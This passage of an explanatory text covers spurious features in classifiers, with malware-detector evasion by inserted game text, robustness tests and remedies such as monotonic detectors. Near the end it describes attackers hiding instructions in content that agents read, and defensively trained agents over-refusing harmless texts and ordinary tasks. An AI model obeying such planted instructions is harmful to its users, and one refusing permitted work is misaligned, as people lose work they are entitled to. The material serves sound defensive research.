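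The tester first picks 300 malicious files at random from recent malware that was not in the training data. The detector must already catch all 300, because a file it misses cannot flip, and none should contain game text yet. The files should come from many malware families, because 300 near-copies of one program would be little more than a single trial.

Next, the tester adds the game text to a copy of each file and checks that the copy still runs and does the same harm. The tester then adds a control to a second copy: the same amount of text in the same place, but from a source with no expected link to harmless software. The control shows how often any addition of that size changes the answer. Without it, an effect can look far more specific to the inserted text than it is, as the random word in one SNLI experiment showed. Random letters would be a poor control because they might look suspicious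 themselves.

Say the detector now passes 45 of the 300 files with game text and 6 of the 300 with control text. The flip rates are 15% (95% interval 11.4% to 19.5%) and 2% (0.9% to 4.3%). Because each file went through both versions, the tester can also compare them directly. If 4 files flipped both times, then b = 41 flipped only with game text and c = 2 only with control text, which gives

difference = (b − c) / n = 39 / 300 = 13 percentage points,

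standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n = 2.05 points.

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, or 9 to 17 points. Game text therefore has a large effect of its own.

Even if no file had flipped, the true flip rate could be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of no flips in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives p = 0.0099, so the tester could be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same bound. An attacker with 10,000 such files might still get nearly 100 through.

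The bound covers only that feature, inserted in that way, in files like those tested. Repeated text had more effect on Cylance's product, and the position of added words affected the phishing detector. The tester should therefore try several amounts and positions.

Recording both the score and the verdict also helps. Adding one reputable domain to the advert lowers its spam score, but not enough to get it past the linear spam filter. The flip rate is therefore zero, but the lower score suggests that adding more domains might get the advert through.

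### Changing the right answer

A tester who suspects that a dataset has shortcuts but can't name them can change only the core feature and check whether the model's prediction changes.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small edits to test examples from ten language datasets, one of which also included images. The edits usually changed the right answer. For instance, one edit turned "fails miserably" in a film review into praise. An original example and its edited versions form a contrast set. Because the edits are small, they tend to preserve any accidental clues in the original.

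The researchers measured contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every version right. Suppose a model relies entirely on a clue that the edit leaves in place, and each set has two versions with opposite answers. The model gives the same answer twice, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero. The two-feature malware detector would behave this way if a tester removed the harmful instructions from malicious files, and the tester would not need to know about commercial text.

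Models did worse on the edited examples in all ten datasets. For four of the datasets, the researchers also tested themselves on at least 100 pairs that other team members wrote. The figures are percentages, and the measure differs between datasets.

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited | Model right on every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 77.8 |
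| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 | 78.8 |
| Quoref (reading comprehension) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES (applying a text to a situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 | 17.6 |

On Quoref, people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so extra difficulty may explain nearly half of the model's drop. It explains almost none of the model's drop on film reviews.

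The most striking case was a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, which scored 95.7% on a standard test. Gardner and colleagues gave it sets of sentences that shared a phrase such as "demanded talks with" but differed in the words that followed, which determine whether "with" belongs to "demanded" or "talks". The parser got every sentence right in only 17.3% of the sets. For each phrase, it seems to have defaulted to one reading, mostly regardless of what followed.

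Writing a thousand edited examples took 17 to 50 hours for most datasets, which is little work compared with building a dataset. But a model can pass a contrast set and still be easy to skew. The linear spam filter might block an advert and correctly pass the same message without its sales pitch, but adding enough reputable domains to the advert would still get it past the filter. The contrast set misses this weakness because none of its messages contains that many domains.

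### Changing what should not matter

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a method from software testing to build CheckList, a tool that helps people think of abilities a language model should have and generate many test cases for each. It has three types of test (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023). A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples of one ability. An invariance test changes the input in ways that shouldn't affect the answer and counts how often the answer changes. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction.

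An insertion test is an invariance test for one suspected feature. CheckList covers whole families of changes, so its users can find features they had not suspected. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment model used CheckList and found new faults in the model, even though they had already tested it extensively. In a separate study, people using CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many faults.

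A model that always gives the same answer would pass every invariance test, so testers need the other two types as well. The tests also cover only the changes that someone thought to include.

An invariance test made only of easy examples would understate how much irrelevant changes affect a model. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented the same multiple-choice questions to a model called Jev in eight ways. Among questions with ten options, Jev changed its choice on 28% to 30% of the easy ones and 65% to 67% of the hard ones. It also lost about half of its initially correct answers on the hard questions, compared with 16% to 20% on the easy ones. Irrelevant changes probably have more influence when a model has little else to base its answer on.

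### Consistency in the newest models

The strongest models of late 2026 also give inconsistent answers to easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions in text and images, arranged in families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%.

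Random errors alone would cause some of that drop. If its errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. A low consistency score therefore doesn't show that a model relies on a spurious feature. A better sign would be a model that answers one variant correctly on every try and another wrongly on every try, because the difference between the variants must then be affecting the answer.

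Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The scores also aren't an estimate of how often these models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers built the families around questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

Any fixed collection like this one becomes less useful over time. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models improved significantly on the exam over six months and invites the public to submit simple questions that models still get wrong.

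### Automated searches for shortcuts

When testers don't know what kind of spurious feature to look for, a program can search for it. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) starts from a model's mistakes. If a model labels both a waterbird and a landbird "waterbird", the two pictures may share an irrelevant feature that leads the model to that label.

The method treats a network as two parts. The first turns an input into a list of numbers, v, and the last layer classifies v. ShortcutProbe looks for a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix A, and keeps only the part of v that lies along them:

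s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ v

The search adjusts A until the last layer, given only s, still produces the model's original answer for both the correctly and the wrongly classified inputs. A penalty keeps s close to v.

Suppose v has two numbers, one for the bird's shape and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. The last layer adds the shape to twice the background, and the model predicts "waterbird" if the total is positive. A landbird on water has v = (−1, +1) and a total of 1, so the model gets it wrong. Keeping only the background direction gives a total of 2, which reproduces the mistake, while keeping only the shape direction gives −1 and the correct prediction, "landbird".

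This method needs no group labels, and it can in principle pick up features too subtle to describe. Zheng and colleagues report that retraining models to ignore the directions it found made them more robust on a range of datasets, which is indirect evidence that the directions were real shortcuts. But the method can only learn from the model's mistakes on the data it receives. If no picture shows graffiti without a train, it cannot discover that the model confuses graffiti with freight cars. It also returns directions inside the network, so someone still has to work out which change to a real input would exploit them.

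*Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for shortcuts in models that classify sequences of measurements, such as heartbeats. For each class, the test averages the gradient of the loss at each point in the sequence and takes the absolute value, δ. The class's score is the largest δ divided by the sum of all the δs, so a high score means that one point dominates.

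To test this, they added a spike to the first point of every training example in one class. On a dataset of hand movements, this reduced a network's test accuracy from 90% to 49%. The spike clearly affected 24 of the 40 datasets. With a threshold of 0.15, their score flagged the altered class in 19 of those 24 and flagged nothing in the original versions.

However, the highest score on an original dataset was 0.146, so a slightly lower threshold would have produced a false alarm. In four of the altered datasets, the method also flagged the class without the spike. It would probably miss less concentrated shortcuts, because a model that relied equally on ten points and nothing else would score only 0.1.

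### Whether explanations reveal an unknown feature

Many audits rely on a person looking at explanations of a model's answers, such as heatmaps from integrated gradients. This approach revealed the horse tag. Adebayo and colleagues tested how well it works when the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

One study tested attribution methods on three planted features: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a slight blur in the background. When images contained the tag, the heatmaps usually highlighted it, but the methods did badly with the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag in networks that did not rely on it, so an auditor could reject a sound model. On images without the tag, the heatmaps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong, and an auditor who doesn't suspect a tag may have no reason to examine images that contain one.

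The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a model that identified dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some received a warning about possible spurious features. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
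|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people a little more cautious about the flawed model, but only those who had both a warning and concept scores from TCAV clearly rejected it. TCAV measures how much a model uses concepts that the user supplies, so those people had effectively been told what to test.

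*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes another way to compare explanation methods when the feature is unknown, and argues that some of these methods may be effective.

One suggested alternative is a self-explaining model, in which one network selects part of a text and a second classifies the text from that selection alone. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) found that this design can create spurious features even when the data has none. If the first network happens to select a full stop more often from positive reviews than from negative ones, the second can learn that a full stop means "positive". To check for this, the researchers trained a third, attacker network to select text from each review that would make the classifier give the wrong answer.

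### Planted flaws and adaptive attacks

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 flaws in an image network to measure whether tools help people find them. Four were triggered by a small patch, four by a visual style such as wood grain, and four by an ordinary object. For example, the network labeled pictures containing a fork as cicadas, though only 31% of the time. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points.

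The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained a patch. Most struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector, even though the hardest part, finding a picture with the trigger, was already done.

They then tried nine tools that generate or search for images that push the network towards a chosen answer. A thousand people looked at the results and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and none worked for the visual styles. People did best when they saw the output of all nine tools, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

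Real audits are probably harder, because the auditor has no list of eight options and real flaws tend to be weaker than planted ones. The comparison between tools is still useful. The automated copy/paste search and the methods behind the bee and traffic-light patches were among the best, and all of them began as ways to attack a model.

This supports testing with an adversary who adapts to the model, using the result of each change to choose the next. An attacker who queried the maximum entropy spam filter needed far fewer added words to get spam past it than one who guessed them, so a fixed test with 20 guessed words might have made the filter look fairly safe.

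An adaptive test measures the attack success rate for a given query budget and level of access. If the attack fails, the model may be sound, or the search may have been too weak. In one case, natural objects rarely fooled a network that artificial patches did fool. An adaptive search may also succeed by exploiting a quirk of one network rather than a spurious feature. This difference matters for deciding how to repair the model, but not for deciding whether to deploy it.

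### What to report beside accuracy

The two malware detectors from the previous section show how much a few extra numbers can change a decision. For the third row, the tester removes the harmful instructions from malicious files. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the core feature's errors on the original and edited files are independent.

| Measure | Two-feature model | Core-only model |
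|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the held-out test | 95% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 90% |
| Contrast pairs with both versions right | 0% | 81% |
| Caught malware that passes after adding commercial text | 100% | 0% |

A useful report includes the number of trials, an interval for each rate, and the control rate for every insertion test. It states which features were tested and how much of each the tester added. For an adaptive search, it states the tester's level of access to the model, the number of queries and the kinds of change allowed. If the training data came from several sources, it also includes results from leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. The results apply only to the trained copy tested, since retraining with a different random seed can change which features the model relies on.

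Testing many features weakens the conclusion about all of them together. If a tester tries 200 features, each with 300 trials and no flips, the upper bound on each feature's flip rate is about 1%. To be 95% confident that all 200 bounds hold, the tester has to raise each one to about 2.7%.

### Why passing every test proves little

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A contrast set can show that a model is wrong near an example but not that it is right there, because nobody can label every possible variation. The other tests in this section have the same limitation.

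Testing words one at a time can miss a spurious feature, because words that have no effect alone can together change the model's prediction. A tester can try each of 100 candidate words alone in 100 experiments, but there are 4,950 pairs and about 17 trillion sets of ten.

Even a far larger set of tests could miss a hidden weakness. If a model that passes were given an extra rule to label a file harmless whenever it contains a particular string of 20 letters, it would almost certainly still pass the same tests, because there are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings. But anyone who knew the string could skew the model. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce that exact rule, but test results alone cannot rule it out.

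A guarantee has to come from knowledge of the model's structure. For a linear filter with known weights and a limit on what a sender can add, anyone can calculate the most the sender could lower an advert's score. If that isn't enough to get the advert past the threshold, no permitted addition will work, including ones that nobody has tried.

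## Can the dependence be removed?

The simplest repair is to remove the feature from the model's input, as Cylance did with the features that were easiest to tamper with. This works only if nothing else in the input carries the same information, and in Fomin's prompt classifier something else apparently did. Most remedies therefore leave the feature in the data and try to reduce the model's reliance on it.

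### Balancing the data

A feature stops predicting the label if it is equally common in every class. Developers can bring the training data closer to this balance by collecting more examples of rare combinations of feature and label, or by discarding examples that are easy to classify from the feature alone. They can also add counterfactual copies, which are training examples with the spurious feature changed and the label kept.

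The earlier example with a core feature x and a background s shows why copies help. The hardest example of class +1 had x = 0.5 and s = +1. If the developer adds a copy with s = −1, a classifier with weight w on x and v on s has to satisfy both

0.5w + v ≥ 1 and 0.5w − v ≥ 1.

The smallest weights that do so are w = 2 and v = 0. The max-margin classifier then ignores the background, and an attacker gains nothing by flipping it.

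Balancing can work very well when the developer knows which feature to balance. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) six open language models on two tasks. In one, the model judged whether a math solution was correct, and the shortcut was a user's opinion at the end of the input. In the other, it judged whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut was the person's gender. One value of the shortcut appeared in 95% of the training examples of one class and 5% of the other, and the test data reversed these proportions.

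The fine-tuned models had an average AUC of 0.062 on the math task, so they ranked a wrong solution above a correct one about 94% of the time. Their average AUC was 0.271 on the biographies. Models fine-tuned on balanced data reached 0.688 on the math task and 0.938 on the biographies.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing can't remove every spurious correlation. In their tiny example dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once in each class, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still get every example right by memorizing the pairs, but it would then probably misread "not very good" as praise. Balancing the pairs too would give every phrase both labels, leaving the model nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether larger datasets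 have a level of balancing that removes all the spurious correlations and keeps enough of the useful ones.

They also doubt that developers should want to remove every dependence on a spurious feature. If someone asks who the president is without giving a year, the current president is a sensible default, even though the answer would be wrong for 2019. Similarly, a reputable domain in an email is decent evidence that the email is legitimate until a spammer exploits it.

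This argument is about removing every spurious correlation, but many developers need to remove only the ones that attackers can use. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some and helps models handle new data. In practice, however, a model may start relying on another feature, as happened with certificate patterns when Mohammed and Zhang balanced packed programs.

Language benchmarks show a similar pattern. Researchers built several of them by filtering out examples that an existing model could easily solve. Within a year or two, the best scores rose from 59% to 86% on one of these, SWAG, and from 47% to 93% on its successor, HellaSWAG. Schwartz and Stanovsky attribute the gains to larger models picking up subtler correlations, though the larger models may also have been better at the task itself.

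### Training for the worst group

Another approach keeps the data and changes what training rewards. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of whichever group the model handles worst:

min over θ of max over g of E[ ℓ(θ; x, y) | group g ].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, ℓ for the loss, and g for a combination of class and spurious feature. The two-feature malware detector from earlier has a lower average error than the core-only one but a higher worst-group error.

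Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO often has little effect on a large network. The network can fit every training example, so the training loss is close to zero in all groups and there is little left to reduce in the worst one. Group DRO worked much better when they prevented a perfect fit, either by penalizing large weights or by stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data, with average accuracy in brackets.

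| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO, usual settings | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% (97.3%) | 76.9% (97.4%) | 86.0% (93.2%) |
| Hair color | 41.1% (94.8%) | 41.1% (94.7%) | 88.3% (91.8%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% (82.5%) | 66.4% (82.0%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

The gains came with a drop of 1 to 4 points in average accuracy. Preventing the model from fitting the training data perfectly isn't enough without the new objective. With a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for group DRO but 21.3% for ordinary training, which improved the average by doing worse on the rare group.

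Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to identify the spurious feature and label it in thousands of examples. Just Train Twice, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues proposed in 2021, avoids most of this work. It trains a first model briefly, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and gives them extra weight when training a second model. If the first model relies on a shortcut, its mistakes will include many examples where the shortcut fails, such as waterbirds on land. Over four tasks, the method closed about three quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. Choosing its settings still requires group labels for a small validation set, which can contain very few examples of the rarest group.

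Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed in 2022 that retraining only a network's last layer, on a small dataset with balanced groups, can match or beat more complicated methods. The earlier layers had often learned the core features even though the network's answers depended on the background. Retraining the last layer can't help when the network never learned the core feature, as happened with the slab features in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

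All three methods help with features that someone has identified or that cause the model to make mistakes on the training data. None of them would protect a malware detector against commercial text if no malicious file in its training data contained such text.

### Models that ignore reassuring evidence

A monotonic classifier provides a guarantee against added content. Its defining property is that

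if xᵢ ≤ xᵢ′ for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′),

where f is the score for malware or spam. If an attacker can only increase features, no change the attacker makes can lower the score.

For the linear spam filter, this means no weight can be negative. Reputable domains can no longer subtract 0.4 each, so an advert that scores 5 still scores at least 5 however many domains the spammer adds. But legitimate mail also loses this reduction. Suppose a newsletter scores 2.5 for its sales language and contains three reputable domains. The old filter gave it 1.3 and let it through, but the new one gives it 2.5 and blocks it. Raising the threshold to 3 would let the newsletter through, along with all spam that scores between 2 and 3.

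The detector must also use only features that adding content to a file can't lower. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that adding text to a file leaves its existing strings in place but lowers the proportion of any byte value that isn't in the added text. Padding could still fool a detector that used such proportions.

*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) examined which features of an existing Windows malware detector an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. Malware authors can easily import an extra library function, but they may still need the ones they already use. They can remove a trusted company's signature from a program but can't easily obtain one, so the researchers used the absence of a signature as the feature. The researchers dropped features that an attacker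 could easily change in both directions, such as network addresses. About 100,000 of the 200,000 features remained.

The monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware, averaged over five test periods, with false alarms on about 1% of harmless files. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6%. Incer and colleagues call this difference the "cost of security", but it reflects both the monotonic rule and the loss of half the features.

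The guarantee also depends on their judgment of what is hard for attackers to change. They dropped the names of mutexes, which some malware uses to avoid infecting a machine twice, because attackers can rename them. But they kept the paths of files that a program opens or writes, and several of the detector's most informative features were specific file names. An attacker could presumably change some of those names too.

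The loss in performance varies with the data. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotonic classifiers averaged 99% accuracy on a small collection of PDF files, with false alarms on under 2% of harmless files. An ordinary neural network was 99.9% accurate, with false alarms on 0.07%. The rise in false alarms could matter a great deal to a company that scans millions of harmless files, even if the loss of accuracy looks small.

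Microsoft put its first monotonic models into Defender, its antivirus product, in late 2018. It says they catch less malware overall than its ordinary models but catch some that those models miss. One of them blocked malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft also says the monotonic design is key to stopping attacks that add text from a computer game, as in the Cylance bypass.

### A smaller cost

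Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, compared ordinary and monotonic detectors on Android apps. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them monthly with 400 newly labeled apps, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Their attacks inserted at most 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious app. They used precomputed effects of each piece on the detector's features, so they did not have to build every altered app.

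The table gives each detector's F1 score, where 100% is perfect. The third column shows the share of malware that the ordinary version first detected but then missed after the strongest attack. None of the monotonic versions missed any.

| Detector | F1, ordinary version | Ordinary version evaded | F1, monotonic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 30.5% | 100% | 23.6% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 38.1% | 100% | 23.9% |
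| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 37.5% | 100% | 13.1% |
| MalSets (new design) | 48.1% | 96.5% | 38.4% |

MalSets pays a cost too, but its monotonic version performs slightly better than the ordinary versions of the other three. It first turns each feature, which is a string of text, into 200 numbers. For each position j, it then keeps only the largest number that any string in the app produces:

r_j(S) = max over s in S of φ_j(s),

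where S is the app's set of strings and φ_j(s) is the number that string s produces at position j. Adding strings can raise these maximums but never lower them. Finally, MalSets adds up the 200 values using weights that can't be negative.

Both parts are necessary. Without the restriction on the final weights, added strings could still raise values that counted as evidence of a harmless app, which is why the ordinary version was so easy to evade. With only the last layer of DeepDrebin restricted, every attack by the strongest method still succeeded, and F1 fell from 37.5% to 17.5%.

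Herzog and colleagues also identify one reason monotonic detectors lose accuracy. Sometimes a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, plus others. A monotonic detector has to give the harmless app at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. This affected 32% of the malware when the detector could read only the 10,000 features in its fixed vocabulary, and 3% when it could read every string, as MalSets does.

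The guarantee covers only additions. An attacker who can remove or disguise malicious features without breaking the program can still lower the score. Herzog and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

### Editing the input

People who use a language model often can't retrain it, but they can change what they give it. In counterfactual test-time augmentation, Matton and colleagues use an editor to produce a version of the input for each possible value of the shortcut. The prediction is a weighted average of the model's answers to these versions:

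f(x) = Σ w_s M(τ(x, s)).

Here τ(x, s) is the input x edited to have shortcut value s, M is the model's predicted probability, and the weights w_s sum to 1. With fixed weights, the weighted average doesn't depend on the original shortcut value, because it always includes every value.

Suppose the relevant content of a biography gives a 70% chance that the person is an attorney, but the model has learned a 95-to-5 association with gender. This association shifts the model's log-odds up or down by ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, so it gives 98% for one gender and 11% for the other. Averaging the two answers gives 54% whichever gender the biography states. A biography whose content gave a 30% chance would average 46%, so the method ranks the two biographies correctly but makes both probabilities too close to 50%. Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights preserve the correct ranking if the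 editor and the model behave ideally. They also propose weights based on the probability the model assigns to each version, and tests for choosing between these weights and a plain average.

On the reversed test data, this combined method raised the AUC from 0.062 to 0.725 for math and from 0.271 to 0.930 for biographies, about as good as training on balanced data. In another experiment, where the fine-tuning had covered only the answers, not the input text, it reached only 0.676 on math, compared with 0.791 for balanced training. Models with no fine-tuning also improved on math, from 0.113 to 0.609. Their original score was presumably so low because they tended to agree with the user, whose opinion was usually misleading in this test.

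The method needs at least one model call for each value of the shortcut, and someone has to know the shortcut and all its values. This is realistic when the shortcut is a stated opinion or a person's gender. It is harder for a spam filter, because spammers can look for another kind of reassuring content when reputable domains no longer get their messages through.

### When a repair creates another problem

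A repair can succeed on the feature it targets but make the model worse in other ways. Reward models often favor long answers, so developers may subtract a penalty for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested how the adjusted reward affects the model trained on it. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with three penalty strengths, including zero, and repeated each run four times.

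| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which has open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a test that used only those would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to earn a high reward had moved from length to confidence. A penalty on length discourages qualifications, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. But shorter answers may also be less accurate because the model reasons less before answering.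 The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the penalty caused harm than that a shift in bias explains the harm.

The researchers also explain why an ordinary check can miss such failures. Suppose that, in an existing collection of answers, a reward R rises with length φ at a rate g. A common repair replaces R with

R′ = R − gφ.

The developer chose g so that the new reward, R′, no longer depends linearly on length in that collection. But training on R′ produces new answers, in which length, confidence and quality may be related differently.

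Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on the original collection can always distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or lowers quality, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof keeps the reward, the repair and the collection the same and changes only the model that training starts from. So the tester has to train a model with the repaired reward, or use that reward to select among new answers, and then measure other biases as well.

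A reanalysis of a published length correction found that it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But when the researchers compared answers to the same question, as a reward model does when it picks the best one, the four strongest models now favored shorter answers on one benchmark. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length preference in either direction. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repairs and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. The Master-RM repair also lacks this evidence.

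Training against imperceptible pixel changes can have a similar effect. Moayeri and colleagues reported in 2022 that image models trained this way relied on backgrounds more than ordinary models did. The max-margin example shows how this can happen. A change of size ε can lower a linear classifier's score by at most ε√(w² + v²). The core-only classifier has weights 2 and 0, so an example with a score of 1 can change class when ε exceeds 0.5. For the classifier with weights 0.8 and 0.6, ε has to exceed 1. Training against small changes therefore favors the classifier that uses the background, even though replacing the whole background can change that classifier's predictions and has no effect on the core-only classifier.

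### Defensive training for agents

Agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Attackers can hide instructions in the emails, web pages and files that agents read, so developers train some agents to resist such instructions. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested the side effects of two of these training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on Llama 3 8B. They used 61 harmless technical texts containing words such as "bypass" and "override", 289 attacks, and 97 ordinary agent tasks.

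| Measure | No defensive training | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts refused | 0% | 70.5% | 24.6% |
| Attacks refused | 82.7% | 37.4% | 26.7% |
| Valid first step on ordinary tasks | 96.9% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 86.6% | 80.4% | 63.9% |

Li and Zhao conclude that the models learned to react to trigger words instead of recognizing threats. The refusals of harmless texts fit that explanation, but they did not compare the same texts with and without the trigger words. SecAlign refused to take the first step in 47.4% of the ordinary tasks, before it had read any outside content, so a general tendency to refuse could explain many of its errors.

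The low figures for attacks also need careful interpretation, because the test counts only a refusal as success. It would fail a model that ignored a hidden instruction and carried on with the user's task.

Some defensive training does much less harm. Meta's version of SecAlign, built on Llama 3.1 8B, took a valid first step in 94.8% of the ordinary tasks and completed 85.6%. But the results for StruQ and SecAlign show that developers should test a defense on whole tasks and on harmless inputs that look like attacks, as well as on attacks.

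### Features that are costly to fake

Developers can also choose features according to what it would cost to change them. Hardt and colleagues formalized this idea in 2016 as strategic classification. In their model, the designer publishes a rule f, and a person with features x responds by choosing new features x′ to maximize

f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is 1 if the rule accepts the person and 0 otherwise, and c is the cost of the change, measured in the same units. The person changes their features only if acceptance is worth the cost. A good rule is accurate after people have responded.

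Suppose getting an advert past a filter is worth $100 to a spammer. Adding reputable domains to the advert costs almost nothing, so a rule that passes adverts containing them will fail. If an account with years of clean history costs $150, a rule that requires one will stop this spammer, but not one who can use the account to send ten such adverts.

Some changes to an input also change the correct answer. A malware author who removes the harmful code from a program has made it harmless. A borrower who pays off debts may become more likely to repay a new loan, while one who only learns which answers the lender favors does not. Miller, Milli and Hardt argued in 2020 that separating real improvement from gaming requires knowing what causes the outcome. Correlations in the training data generally aren't enough to determine this, just as they weren't enough for Tong and colleagues to identify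 which features a malicious PDF needs.

There is a persuasive case for choosing features that are hard to fake, but only some detectors have enough of them. In the monotonic detector built by Incer and colleagues, the feature that the decision trees used most often was a reputation score based on how many computers had run the program. This feature was useful and would also be hard to fake. But *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* rejects relying only on features that are hard to modify, because malware authors can easily change almost every feature at least partly. The monotonic approach has a weaker requirement, since attackers may change a feature as long as they can only move it in the direction that looks more suspicious.

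Features that are hard to fake can also predict poorly. A cautious developer would exclude silence because it is easy to add to a fake recording, but when Müller and colleagues trained fake-speech detectors without it, error rates were several times as high.

Microsoft reports that attackers have impersonated legitimate businesses to obtain signatures from trusted authorities, even though such signatures should be hard for malware authors to get. LockerGoga, ransomware that attackers used against industrial companies in 2019, carried such a signature. Microsoft's monotonic models ignore signatures that make a file look safe. The detector built by Incer and colleagues counts a signature as evidence of safety if it comes from a company on a checked list. This keeps some useful evidence but leaves the detector exposed to anyone who can obtain one of those signatures.

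### Combining defenses

A company can use more than one detector. Incer and colleagues combined an ordinary detector with a monotonic one and blocked a file if either flagged it. To keep false alarms near 1%, they required stronger evidence before either detector flagged a file. The table compares the results under the worst-case assumption that adding content always defeats the ordinary detector.

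| Detector | Malware caught, no attack | Malware caught if every attacker adds content |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74% | 0% |
| Monotonic | 62% | 62% |
| Either one | 73% | 56% |

If attackers add content to a share q of malware, the ordinary detector catches 74(1 − q)% and the combination catches (73 − 17q)%. The combination does better once q exceeds about 2%. The monotonic detector alone beats the ordinary one once q exceeds about 16%, but beats the combination only above about 65%. These percentages are approximate because the figures come from slightly different tests.

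If a monotonic detector and an ordinary one can each block a file, a benign verdict from the ordinary detector can't cancel an alarm from the monotonic one. Microsoft instead feeds its classifiers' outputs into another model. That model could lose the guarantee if the ordinary classifiers can override the monotonic ones, and Microsoft doesn't say whether they can.

Microsoft has added another layer of protection that monitors what programs do when they run, so text that a program never uses should make no difference to it. Attackers could respond by adding harmless actions too. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) proposes classifiers for which each new action in a program's log can make the program look more suspicious but never less.

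Layers help most when they have different weaknesses. If two detectors each miss 10% of malware and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. If both treat commercial text as a sign that a file is safe, an attacker can use that text to evade both. Each layer also adds false alarms, so a company with several layers usually has to set each one to require stronger evidence before flagging a file, as Incer and colleagues did.

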